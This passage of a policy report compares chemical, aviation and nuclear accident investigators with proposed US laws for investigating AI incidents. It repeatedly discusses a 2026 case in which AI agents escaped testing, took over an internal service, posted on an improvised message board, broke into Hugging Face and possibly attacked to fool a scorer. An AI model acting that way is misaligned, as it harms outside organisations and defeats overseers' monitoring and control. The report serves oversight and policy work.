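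According to Okuyama, TEPCO's report on Fukushima did not mention that the company's president had overruled his engineers. On 14 March 2011, engineers at the plant and at head office wanted to release pressure from reactor 2's containment vessel before pumping in water. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission had suggested the opposite order, and TEPCO's president, Shimizu, who had no training in nuclear engineering, told the plant manager, Yoshida, to follow the suggestion. The report explained that the plan had changed, so readers could learn the technical sequence, but not that TEPCO needed a rule about who may overrule engineers in an emergency. TEPCO's 2013 reform plan gave the commander on site the final decision.

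## What happens to an investigation's recommendations

TEPCO changed its emergency rules voluntarily, because none of the Fukushima investigators could order it to. The CSB and NTSB cannot order changes either. They publish recommendations, and the company, trade association or regulator concerned decides whether to follow them.

### Why investigators cannot give orders

A board that issued orders would have to investigate its own safeguards when they failed, and it would spend much more time in court. The CSB's statute bars judges from reviewing the board's reports, which is fair only because the reports are not binding. If the board could make a company spend $50 million on new equipment, the company would need a right of appeal, and a court might overturn a finding that was only probable.

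Investigators also study one accident at a time, but a regulator has to ask what a measure would cost at thousands of other plants, and whether companies could save more lives by spending the money on something else.

The drawback is that a company can ignore the advice. In 2021 an explosion at Yenkin-Majestic's resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed a worker. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that the company has not answered letters from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), including one sent after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime connected with the explosion. Yenkin-Majestic had to answer the prosecutors, but ignoring the CSB harms only its reputation.

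### The duty to answer

American regulators must at least reply to recommendations. The EPA and the Department of Labor have 180 days to answer the CSB, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer the NTSB. Under the CSB's statute, the EPA must explain any refusal and any plan to act later than the board proposed, and the board must tell Congress every year what the agencies have done.

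A written refusal to adopt a recommendation is useful because it identifies the official who refused. If the same kind of accident happens again, the victims and Congress can read why that official thought the precaution unnecessary.

Agencies that miss the deadline for responding to a recommendation face no penalty. In September 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA, part of the Department of Labor, to tighten its rules on chemicals that can react violently. EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) reported that by the following April OSHA and the EPA had both broken the law by missing the deadline, and that nobody expected them to face consequences. When a recipient doesn't reply, the CSB waits 270 days before it classes this as an unacceptable response.

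In July 2013 the board held a public meeting about seven recommendations that OSHA had not carried out, some prompted by accidents as far back as 2001. The Pump Handle's *US Chemical Safety Board to hit hard on OSHA's inaction* (2013) noted beforehand that the board rarely called another federal agency's response unacceptable. The board called OSHA's response unacceptable on all seven, including the request for a combustible dust standard.

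The American deadlines bind only government departments. European Union law on air accidents gives anyone who receives a safety recommendation, including a manufacturer, 90 days to say what they will do about it or why they will do nothing. A law on AI incidents should follow the European rule, since most recommendations would go to developers.

### How many recommendations succeed, and how quickly

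CSB staff track each recommendation until the board votes to close it, and the public can look up its status. In August 2026, the counter on the CSB's *RSS Feeds* page showed 1,054 recommendations, and 927 of them (88%) were closed.

Some recommendations are closed without being adopted. The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, an older breakdown, covers 788 recommendations from the board's first two decades. Recipients had done what the board wanted, or something it considered as good, in 523 of the 599 closed cases. Among the other 76, the recipient had refused or never replied in 23 cases, and 44 recommendations no longer applied, for example because a plant had shut. If the proportions are similar today, recipients have adopted about 77% of all CSB recommendations. The NTSB has long reported a rate of a little over 80%.

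Both rates count a letter the same as a federal regulation. According to the CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, the board reported in May 2026 on an explosion at a food-colouring plant in Kentucky and asked a trade association to warn its members about overheated sugar ingredients. The association did so, and the board soon closed the item. But the same page lists changes to the International Fire Code that the board requested in 2003 and 2008, and those are still open. A board could raise its rate by asking for less, so a funding committee should not judge it by the rate alone.

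A recipient can also adopt a measure and later drop it. Under the CSB's internal rules, staff should therefore periodically survey important closed recommendations to check that people still follow them.

The same page gives the dates of recent final reports, which suggest that the board has become faster since it cleared its backlog.

| Accident | Date | Final report | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
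| Bio-Lab fire, Louisiana | August 2020 | April 2023 | 32 |
| Foundation Food Group nitrogen leak, Georgia | January 2021 | December 2023 | 34 |
| LyondellBasell acid release, Texas | July 2021 | May 2023 | 22 |
| Givaudan explosion, Kentucky | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 |
| Shell furnace explosion, Pennsylvania | June 2025 | September 2026 | 15 |

These five cases may not be typical, but even the quickest took more than twice the six months that the Senate committee had considered normal. The Shell case was also fairly simple. Someone had opened valves by mistake, and gas flowed back into a lit furnace (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). In fifteen months, an AI developer may have replaced the model involved in an incident twice. An AI board would therefore need to make urgent recommendations within weeks and explain the full causes later. The CSB did this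 at Texas City, but more slowly. It made its first urgent recommendation almost five months after the explosion and published its full report after two years.

### Texas City: what BP and the industry did

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the top and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near contractors' trailers, which BP had for convenience placed as close as 121 feet from the unit.

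The board found causes at every level of the company. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row, and BP had cut spending on training and maintenance at a refinery it knew was in poor condition. The board made 26 recommendations to nine organisations, and the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* lists the outcome of each recommendation. BP received twelve, and the board has closed all of them as satisfied.

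The CSB's most urgent recommendation was that BP's directors pay for an independent panel on the company's safety culture. Former secretary of state James Baker led the panel, which reported in January 2007, two months before the CSB finished its own investigation. BP also retrained operators, put more staff on duty during start-ups and appointed several directors to oversee safety.

This did not necessarily make BP safe. OSHA reinspected Texas City in 2009 and proposed penalties of $87 million, a record at the time, largely because BP had not corrected hazards it had promised to correct. BP sold the refinery in 2013. In 2022 a vessel overflowed at a refinery that BP ran in Toledo, Ohio, and the resulting fire killed two workers. In its report on Toledo, the CSB criticized companies for not applying the lessons of earlier accidents, and cited Texas City as a case that everyone in the industry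 should know. The board can record that BP trained its operators at one refinery, but it can infer little from that about how people at another will behave 15 years later.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, received five recommendations. It dealt with the trailers quickly, and by March 2008 the board had accepted a new standard that keeps lightweight wooden trailers out of hazardous areas. Other subjects took much longer. The API published a standard on measuring safety performance in 2010, but the board did not accept it until 2022, and then as an alternative to what the board had asked for. The board accepted the standard on fatigue in 2021.

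The board had wanted the United Steelworkers to help write both of those standards, but the union walked out in 2009, complaining that the industry had too many of the seats. Asking a trade association to act is often the fastest way to change what companies do, because the association doesn't need permission from Congress or the White House. But the industry then writes the rule, and OSHA has often relied on such rules.

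There is some evidence that the changes protected people. When a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded in 2018, an operator survived in a thick-walled control room and told investigators that the room had been worth the money. The CSB links the refinery's precautions to the Texas City explosion. This link is plausible for the blast-resistant trailers that the refinery required from 2013, but the refinery had begun moving trailers away in the early 2000s, possibly before that explosion.

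### Texas City: what OSHA did

The CSB also blamed the regulator, OSHA, which had chosen sites to inspect by their injury rates. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, and a refinery can have few of those and still be at high risk of an explosion. Before the accident, OSHA had carried out very few thorough inspections of dangerous processes, and few of its inspectors knew how to do them.

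The board made three recommendations to OSHA. The first was for a national programme of refinery inspections, which OSHA launched in June 2007, less than three months after the report. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015), inspectors visited 61 refineries and issued 1,288 citations, with proposed penalties of more than $9.3 million. Only 27 of the citations concerned the kind of drum and stack that failed at Texas City. Other violations were apparently common, so the board had been right that OSHA was missing them.

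The board also asked for more and better-trained inspectors. OSHA eventually trained 411 federal and 293 state staff in process safety, but it replaced the lengthy inspections the board wanted with a shorter method based on a changing list of questions. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) records that the board accepted this as an alternative 12 years after its request.

OSHA has not carried out the third recommendation. Its rules require companies to review the safety of equipment changes, but not of mergers, staff cuts or budget cuts. The CSB thought the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed such changes, and asked OSHA to require these reviews. In March 2025 this recommendation was the only one of the 26 still open, and OSHA's response was marked unacceptable. The federal agenda of September 2025, published by govinfo, lists a revision of the process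 safety rules under long-term actions, and ISHN's *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action* calls it a distant prospect.

An industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, did publish guidance on managing such changes. A careful company can follow it, but one that is cutting its safety budget is unlikely to volunteer for a review of the cuts.

OSHA took the steps its own staff could carry out but not those that required a new regulation. Capture might explain this, but so might the years of consultation and White House review that a regulation needs. The CSB could not determine which explanation was right or force a decision, but it kept the failure on a public list for 18 years. An investigator inside the Department of Labor would have found that difficult.

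### NAIIC's seven recommendations

NAIIC gave its recommendations to Japan's Diet and disbanded. The law requires the Cabinet to report to the Diet every year on what it has done about the recommendations, but it does not require the Diet to discuss the report.

| NAIIC's recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. A permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator, with expert advisers | The lower house has a special committee, which gained an advisory board in 2017 |
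| 2. Clear responsibilities in a crisis | The Diet changed the emergency laws, but the Asia Pacific Initiative saw no effective command structure in the response to COVID-19 |
| 3. Long-term health care, radiation monitoring and decontamination | Health surveys continue, and crews had cleaned most areas outside the worst zones by 2018 |
| 4. Reform of TEPCO and closer monitoring of power companies | TEPCO adopted a reform plan in 2013, but had serious security failures at another plant by 2021 |
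| 5. An independent, open and expert regulator | The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the NSC in September 2012 |
| 6. New nuclear laws, including a duty to upgrade old plants | The duty took effect in July 2013 |
| 7. Further independent commissions on unresolved questions | The Diet has not created a system of them |

NAIIC deserves little credit for the two largest changes, the new regulator and the duty to upgrade. The Diet passed the law that created both in June 2012, before NAIIC reported on 5 July. Politicians had already concluded from the accident that NISA had to be replaced.

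Before the duty to upgrade, often called back-fitting, became law, NISA could ask companies to check old reactors against new earthquake guidelines, but no law required them to rebuild anything. Now a reactor that does not meet a new standard is not allowed to run.

The recommendations for the Diet itself have fared worst. By 2018, according to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, the lower house had called NAIIC's members to a hearing only once, and the upper house had done nothing substantial. A former member, Nomura Shuya, told the Asia Pacific Initiative's follow-up inquiry that members would have liked to re-examine the accident themselves but needed legal authority to reconvene. The inquiry's organisers thought the Diet should have planned for a review from the start. NAIIC had asked for a third party to study whether the earthquake damaged reactor 1. The nuclear regulator, which is not quite a third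 party, took up the question and in 2014 sided with those who blamed the tsunami.

### Is the new regulator any better?

In 2018 Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismissed the new authority as "only amounting to cosmetic changes". They wrote that it lacked independence and openness, and that Japan's safety requirements were still below international standards. They based the last claim on what unnamed foreign experts had told Kurokawa. NAIIC's report had warned against merely renaming institutions, so Kurokawa was judging the reform by his own commission's standard.

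The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation in January 2016. The review's leader, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, said that Japan had a comprehensive framework but that its inspectors could not react quickly to a problem. He wanted them to be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time. The Diet changed the law in 2017, and inspectors gained that freedom in 2020. This recommendation from outside Japan succeeded within about four years, perhaps because the agency had arranged to return and check.

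The authority has since made decisions that NISA probably would not have made. In 2020 both reactors at the Sendai plant had to stop because their owner had not finished backup control centres for use after a terrorist attack. The authority had refused the owner's request for more time, whereas NISA said nothing when TEPCO once gave itself six extra years.

In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected a reactor restart for the first time. It put the burden of proof on Japan Atomic Power, which could not rule out an active fault beneath reactor 2 at its Tsuruga plant. The company had also rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application. It may apply again, but the reactor earns nothing in the meantime.

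The Hamaoka case reflects less well on the authority. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated its earthquake estimates for two reactors there. It had told the authority that it ran batches of 20 simulations and used the one nearest the average, but company staff appear to have picked a convenient result and assembled a batch around it. The authority responded firmly, stopping its review of the reactors and beginning an inspection of the company. However, it had been examining the application for more than a decade and learned of the problem from a whistleblower. The authority's staff had evidently checked the calculations they received but could not tell how the company had selected them.

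Political pressure has also continued. In 2023 the government wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years. The authority's five commissioners agreed to new rules in an unusual four-to-one vote, and the Diet moved the limit on reactors' lifetimes into a law that the industry ministry administers. The authority still decides whether an old reactor is safe. But its staff had discussed the change privately with that ministry before the commissioners took it up, and NAIIC had wanted that kind of contact on the record.

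The regulator has the power to stop a reactor and has used it, so calling it "cosmetic" was too harsh. The word does fairly describe the Diet's supervision of the regulator, which matters most if the regulator weakens.

### Air crash reports that never appear

Recommendations can help only if people can read them. Annex 13, the international rules on air accident investigation, generally calls for a final report within a year. Yet investigators publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), a Reuters story from November. Mark Searle, safety director of the airlines' trade association IATA, said the figure was not improving.

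China has not published a final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash, which killed 132 people. In 2025 its aviation regulator reportedly refused a request for information because disclosure might endanger national security and social stability. India's report on the June 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, is also late, but only by a few months, and large investigations often take two years.

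Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that countries usually say they have too few qualified investigators. Some cases are also sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. More money and foreign help could solve the staff shortage, but they wouldn't help when a government dislikes the findings. The international rules include no penalty for failing to publish them.

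Unpublished reports do less harm in aviation than they would in AI. Two manufacturers build most large airliners, and they usually take part in the investigation, so they learn what went wrong even if the public does not. If an AI investigation stays secret, only the developer that had the accident learns from it. A statute should therefore set a date for publication, and a board that misses it should have to publish the facts it has established so far and its reasons for the delay.

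### What an AI report should contain

Other developers need enough detail to check whether their own systems could fail in the same way. If they learn that hundreds of agents with impossible tasks shared one internal service and could leave messages on it, an engineer could look for the same arrangement that afternoon. "The agents escaped through a software weakness" is too vague to test.

| Subject | Publish | Withhold |
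|---|---|---|
| The escape | Which defences failed, in what order, and why | Working attack code, and any flaw that users have not yet had time to repair |
| The task | Instructions, tools, permissions and the number of agents | Customers' private data, and answers to tests still in use |
| The agents' reasoning | Excerpts, and how the investigators chose them | Passwords, names, and instructions for making weapons |
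| Detection | Each alert, when it came, and what staff decided | Exact settings that would help someone avoid the alarm |
| Training | Whether the developer had rewarded similar behaviour | The rest of the training method |
| Reruns | The number of attempts, how often the failure recurred, and which changes reduced it | Prompts that reliably defeat safeguards |

Reports should include remedies that failed as well as those that worked, or each developer will try the failed ones again. They should also list the missing evidence, as Wijk and colleagues did in their report on the July attack.

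A board should later publish most of what it withholds for security. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, and a board could use the same period unless it has a specific reason to wait longer. The board should state in the report what kind of information it has removed. Developers with similar systems could read the full version if they agree to keep it confidential, so that they can fix the weakness before attackers learn of it.

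Developers train new models on public text, so publishing a detailed account of how agents deceived a monitor could put it in the training data of later agents, a risk that air accident investigators do not face. A board could keep the most instructive transcripts behind a login and add a marker that lets developers filter the report out of their training data. Neither precaution is reliable once people quote the report elsewhere, but withholding the report is also risky, because developers who never learn how the monitor failed will probably build another with the same fault.

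## Proposals for investigating AI incidents, compared

Most of the AI bills before the US Congress would help the government hear about incidents or stop dangerous models, but few would assign anyone to find out why an incident happened. None had become law by early December 2026, and any not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, which would give them a chance to improve the designs.

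### Markey's investigation board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. The bill would create a body much like the CSB and NTSB (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint its five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators' enforcement and would not assign "legal fault or liability".

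Markey's proposal would also let the board examine gaps in federal oversight. The board could therefore investigate an AI regulator that companies had captured, as well as the developer, as NAIIC investigated both Japan's nuclear regulator and the operator of the Fukushima plant.

The proposal's weak point is its trigger: the board would review only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses. Hugging Face is a private company, but the board might claim authority over the case because the government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute this, as Transocean's disputed the CSB's authority. Anthropic's model did reach a federal system when it filed visa applications, but filling in a public form isn't really hacking. The board would also have no role if an AI system misread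 thousands of X-rays. Congress could settle the Hugging Face question by covering any break-in by an AI agent at an outside organisation.

The board would have to coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. It might also need to criticise the Secretary's department, because the main regulatory bills would put the new AI regulator there.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports on another proposal from November. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, but to investigate an unwilling developer, it would need the subpoena power and full-time members that the old board lacked. It should also be outside the Department of Homeland Security, because that department includes CISA, whose advice to companies might have contributed to an incident.

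Senator Mark Warner's bill would require the Commerce Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The Secretary and the heads of agencies such as CISA would choose its members. The board might not be independent, because officials rarely choose people who are eager to investigate them.

### Bills that leave the regulator to examine itself

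Markey's bill is the only main federal proposal that would clearly separate the investigator from the regulator. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Each bill would leave that regulator to judge whether its own rules had failed.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This one official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private firms that assess developers' safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

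The bill's reporting rule improves on California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report any of four kinds of incident, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four require no harm. Loss of control over a model is enough by itself, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer whose agents had started an improvised message board would decide for itself whether it had lost control of them.

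After a report, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A licensed firm would carry out the assessment. It would have the right to see unredacted records and systems and to talk to staff, which METR and Redwood did not have in August. A developer that obstructed the assessment would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

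But the developer hires the firm, and the bill doesn't require a new one after an incident. Suppose a firm approves a developer's safeguards in March, and the developer's agents escape in July. If the same firm then assesses what went wrong, it may have to admit that it missed something. The Under Secretary must revoke a firm's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless the firm had already identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This rule encourages the firm to be candid in March, but after the escape it gives the firm a strong reason to conclude that it had warned the developer, or that the safeguards were adequate and the escape was a fluke. Congress could fix this by requiring a different firm, chosen by someone other than the developer, after any serious incident.

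As the bill's one outside check, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the assessment firms were independent of the AI industry. It would not investigate particular incidents.

The public would learn less from the FRONTIER Act than its sponsors suggest. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Erin Houchin said the OpenAI escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the July text, the Under Secretary's annual report on incidents would be anonymized and aggregated, and would begin only in 2028. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their assessments, though, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad. That is better than the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI had the final say.

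Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill gives any member of the public, including employees, a confidential channel for reporting incidents, but not for reporting breaches of the rules. The Hamaoka case shows how much a regulator can miss without whistleblowers.

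Another critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, concerns the Under Secretary's resources. An official with few staff would have to get information from the developers and the firms they pay, and would be open to capture through that dependence even if nobody lobbied.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as a draft. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. According to Transformer, the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have noticed the alert about the agents' message board and been less willing than the staff to let the test continue. But an evaluator who had noticed nothing would become a witness after the attack, and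 so should not help investigate it.

| | Markey's board | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | A report of any of four kinds of incident, after which Commerce may order an assessment | Developers' incident reports |
| Powers | Subpoenas | Assessors' right to records, staff and systems, backed by fines | Government evaluators inside companies |
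| Independence | Five members confirmed by the Senate | The developer hires the assessor and Commerce licenses it | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Blame | No findings of fault or liability | Assessors may refer violations to the Attorney General | Civil penalties, and liability for models' unintended acts against third parties |
| Follow-up | Findings for companies and the government | The developer has 14 days to describe its fixes to the assessor | Emergency authority to stop a dangerous model |

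Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. Requiring approval makes it harder for an office to examine its own decisions, because an office that had passed a model as safe would be embarrassed if the model later caused harm. A release rule also does little about models that escape during testing, before anyone has asked for approval.

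The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is an older proposal, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were about to introduce when PYMNTS published *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, sometimes in secret, to estimate how likely they were to cause incidents. Such testing is useful, but it doesn't explain incidents that have already happened, and the Hugging Face attack itself began in a test. Under the bill's text, on congress.wiki, the department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include an investigation board.

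A bipartisan "kill switch" bill has the clearest rule on preserving evidence. It would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep forensic records, including model weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. The bill would also let regulators limit or shut down a model, so it too combines investigation with control.

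Rep. Nathaniel Moran supports that bill and also sponsored the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers would report incidents to the Commerce Secretary (see the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). If Congress passed both, a developer might have to report the same incident to two departments, which would be a nuisance but would also make the report harder to suppress.

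### Proposals from outside Congress

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argued in the Guardian in September that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a separate federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony and to bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length.

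The plan also limits investigations in ways that developers should welcome. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and stay within the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority. It is hard to decide what counts as "within the incident". OpenAI tried to define the incident by choosing a time window, which excluded the weeks when staff could have acted on warnings. The investigators should therefore decide how far back the causes go.

 

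The seven recommendations that GovAI, a research institute, published on 18 September cover more of the process than any of the bills. Developers would report near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use, and the law would specify what data they must preserve. Serious enough cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them and shared the lessons. GovAI also wants a trial of safe harbours and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever ran it. But an independent investigation need not be governmental, so a legislature that adopted this plan would still have to decide who appoints the investigators.

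Under Ortega's proposal, developers would write a document before releasing a model, arguing that the model does not threaten national security. A developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. This avoids having to list every kind of accident in advance. However, a developer that made fewer or vaguer claims would have fewer incidents to report, so somebody would have to check the document first. The proposal also concentrates on models already released to the public, so it would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

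### Objections to an investigation board

Investigators can learn a lot about an AI incident, though some people doubt that they can establish why the system acted as it did. Ortega acknowledged in 2025 that tools for examining a model's inner workings could not reliably explain its outputs. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless identified conditions that contributed to the July attack, such as impossible tasks, and a board could test such findings with reruns. It could also study managers' decisions through emails and testimony, as accident investigators do. Its conclusions about a model's motives would be weaker, and it should label them as probable.

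AI incidents also happen in industries that already have investigators. The NTSB should lead the inquiry into a crash by a self-driving lorry, because it has expertise in roads and brakes. But suppose the same model controls lorries and schedules hospital patients, and fails at both. Each industry's investigators might blame a local fault and miss the shared cause. An AI board could lend specialists to other investigators and compare their cases, and lead an investigation only where no existing body is responsible.

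Developers worry about protecting their secrets. Industry resisted the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text partly addresses this concern by letting developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Those limits may suit a routine audit, but an investigator needs notes to prove later what a log contained. A board should therefore agree to work in secure rooms but refuse limits on the records it keeps.

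At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members suggested that current legislation might already provide suitable means of enforcement (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the laws it had (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). They may be right about enforcement, but enforcing a hacking law means proving that someone broke it. An agency can fail to do that and never learn why the agents escaped. House Democrats plan investigations of their own. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they have few engineers and their priorities change with elections.

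The industry could capture the board too. A board that cannot grant licences or impose fines has less to offer a developer than a regulator does, but a reassuring report would still be valuable. A captured board might even be worse than none, because journalists and legislators would stop looking into a company once the board had cleared it. The best protection is to publish the evidence along with the conclusions, so that outsiders can check whether it supports them.

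The objection about national borders has the weakest reply. Australian investigators could examine the government statistics portal that OpenAI's agents had breached, but OpenAI held the transcripts. An American board could demand the transcripts and share them under an agreement with Australia. Neither country could do much if a developer in China refused to cooperate.

### A minimal statute, applied to the Hugging Face incident

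A short statute could combine the five parts:

1. Developers report within 72 hours when an agent acts outside its training or test environment without instructions, or takes control of a system it was not given. A senior officer signs the report. If an agent breaks into another organisation, the board must investigate.
2. Developers preserve evidence as soon as they suspect an incident. The board can search systems, issue subpoenas, question people under oath and order reruns.
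3. The board belongs to no department, and Congress funds it a year in advance. Its career staff open the compulsory cases.
4. The board does not rule on liability. Courts may use its evidence but not its conclusions, and nobody may use employees' statements against them.
5. The board decides what to publish. Anyone who receives a recommendation has 90 days to answer in public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the statute would have required |
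|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent on the internet without permission | A signed report by about 29 May |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | A report by 8 July, and a copy of the service before anyone replaced it |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing yet, because nobody had identified them |
| 20 July | OpenAI had evidence that the intruders were its own agents | A compulsory investigation |
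| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports | Urgent recommendations at about this time, with answers due by late November |

A senior officer's signature might have made the most difference. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not recognized the importance of the message board. Under this statute, a senior officer would have signed a report about an escaped agent six weeks before the attack, so OpenAI's leaders could not later have said that nobody had told them. The statute's investigation board could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, and its analysts might have thought the report minor.

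The July report would probably have come too late, because OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the deadline. The duty to preserve evidence would have helped more, because investigators could have searched the copied storage for the earlier message board instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical.

Reliable tracing of agents, as GovAI recommends, might have closed the four-day gap between Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach and OpenAI's discovery of its own part in it.

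Once the compulsory investigation began, the board could have arrived within a day or two, whereas METR and Redwood first visited on 29 July. The board would have set its own scope, so it could have asked who approved the restart, what they knew about the message board, and whether anyone had objected. Staff could have answered without fearing that prosecutors would use their statements. The board could also have ordered reruns of the deactivated model to test whether the agents attacked to fool the scorer.

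The voluntary inquiry would still have been faster. Its investigators reported about four weeks after they arrived, whereas the quickest of the CSB's recent major reports took 15 months. At that pace, the board's full report would appear in October 2027. The board could shorten the wait by hiring METR's researchers, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and publishing their factual findings early.

Some questions would have remained open even then. Investigators could not be sure that the agents' written reasoning showed why they acted, or that no agent had falsified its transcript without being detected. They could test whether OpenAI's training had made the agents more likely to collaborate only if the company still had earlier versions of the models. The posts on the German website would be hard to attribute if the site's records were gone. No one could establish whether a report in May would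 have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's leaders might have read it and let the tests continue.
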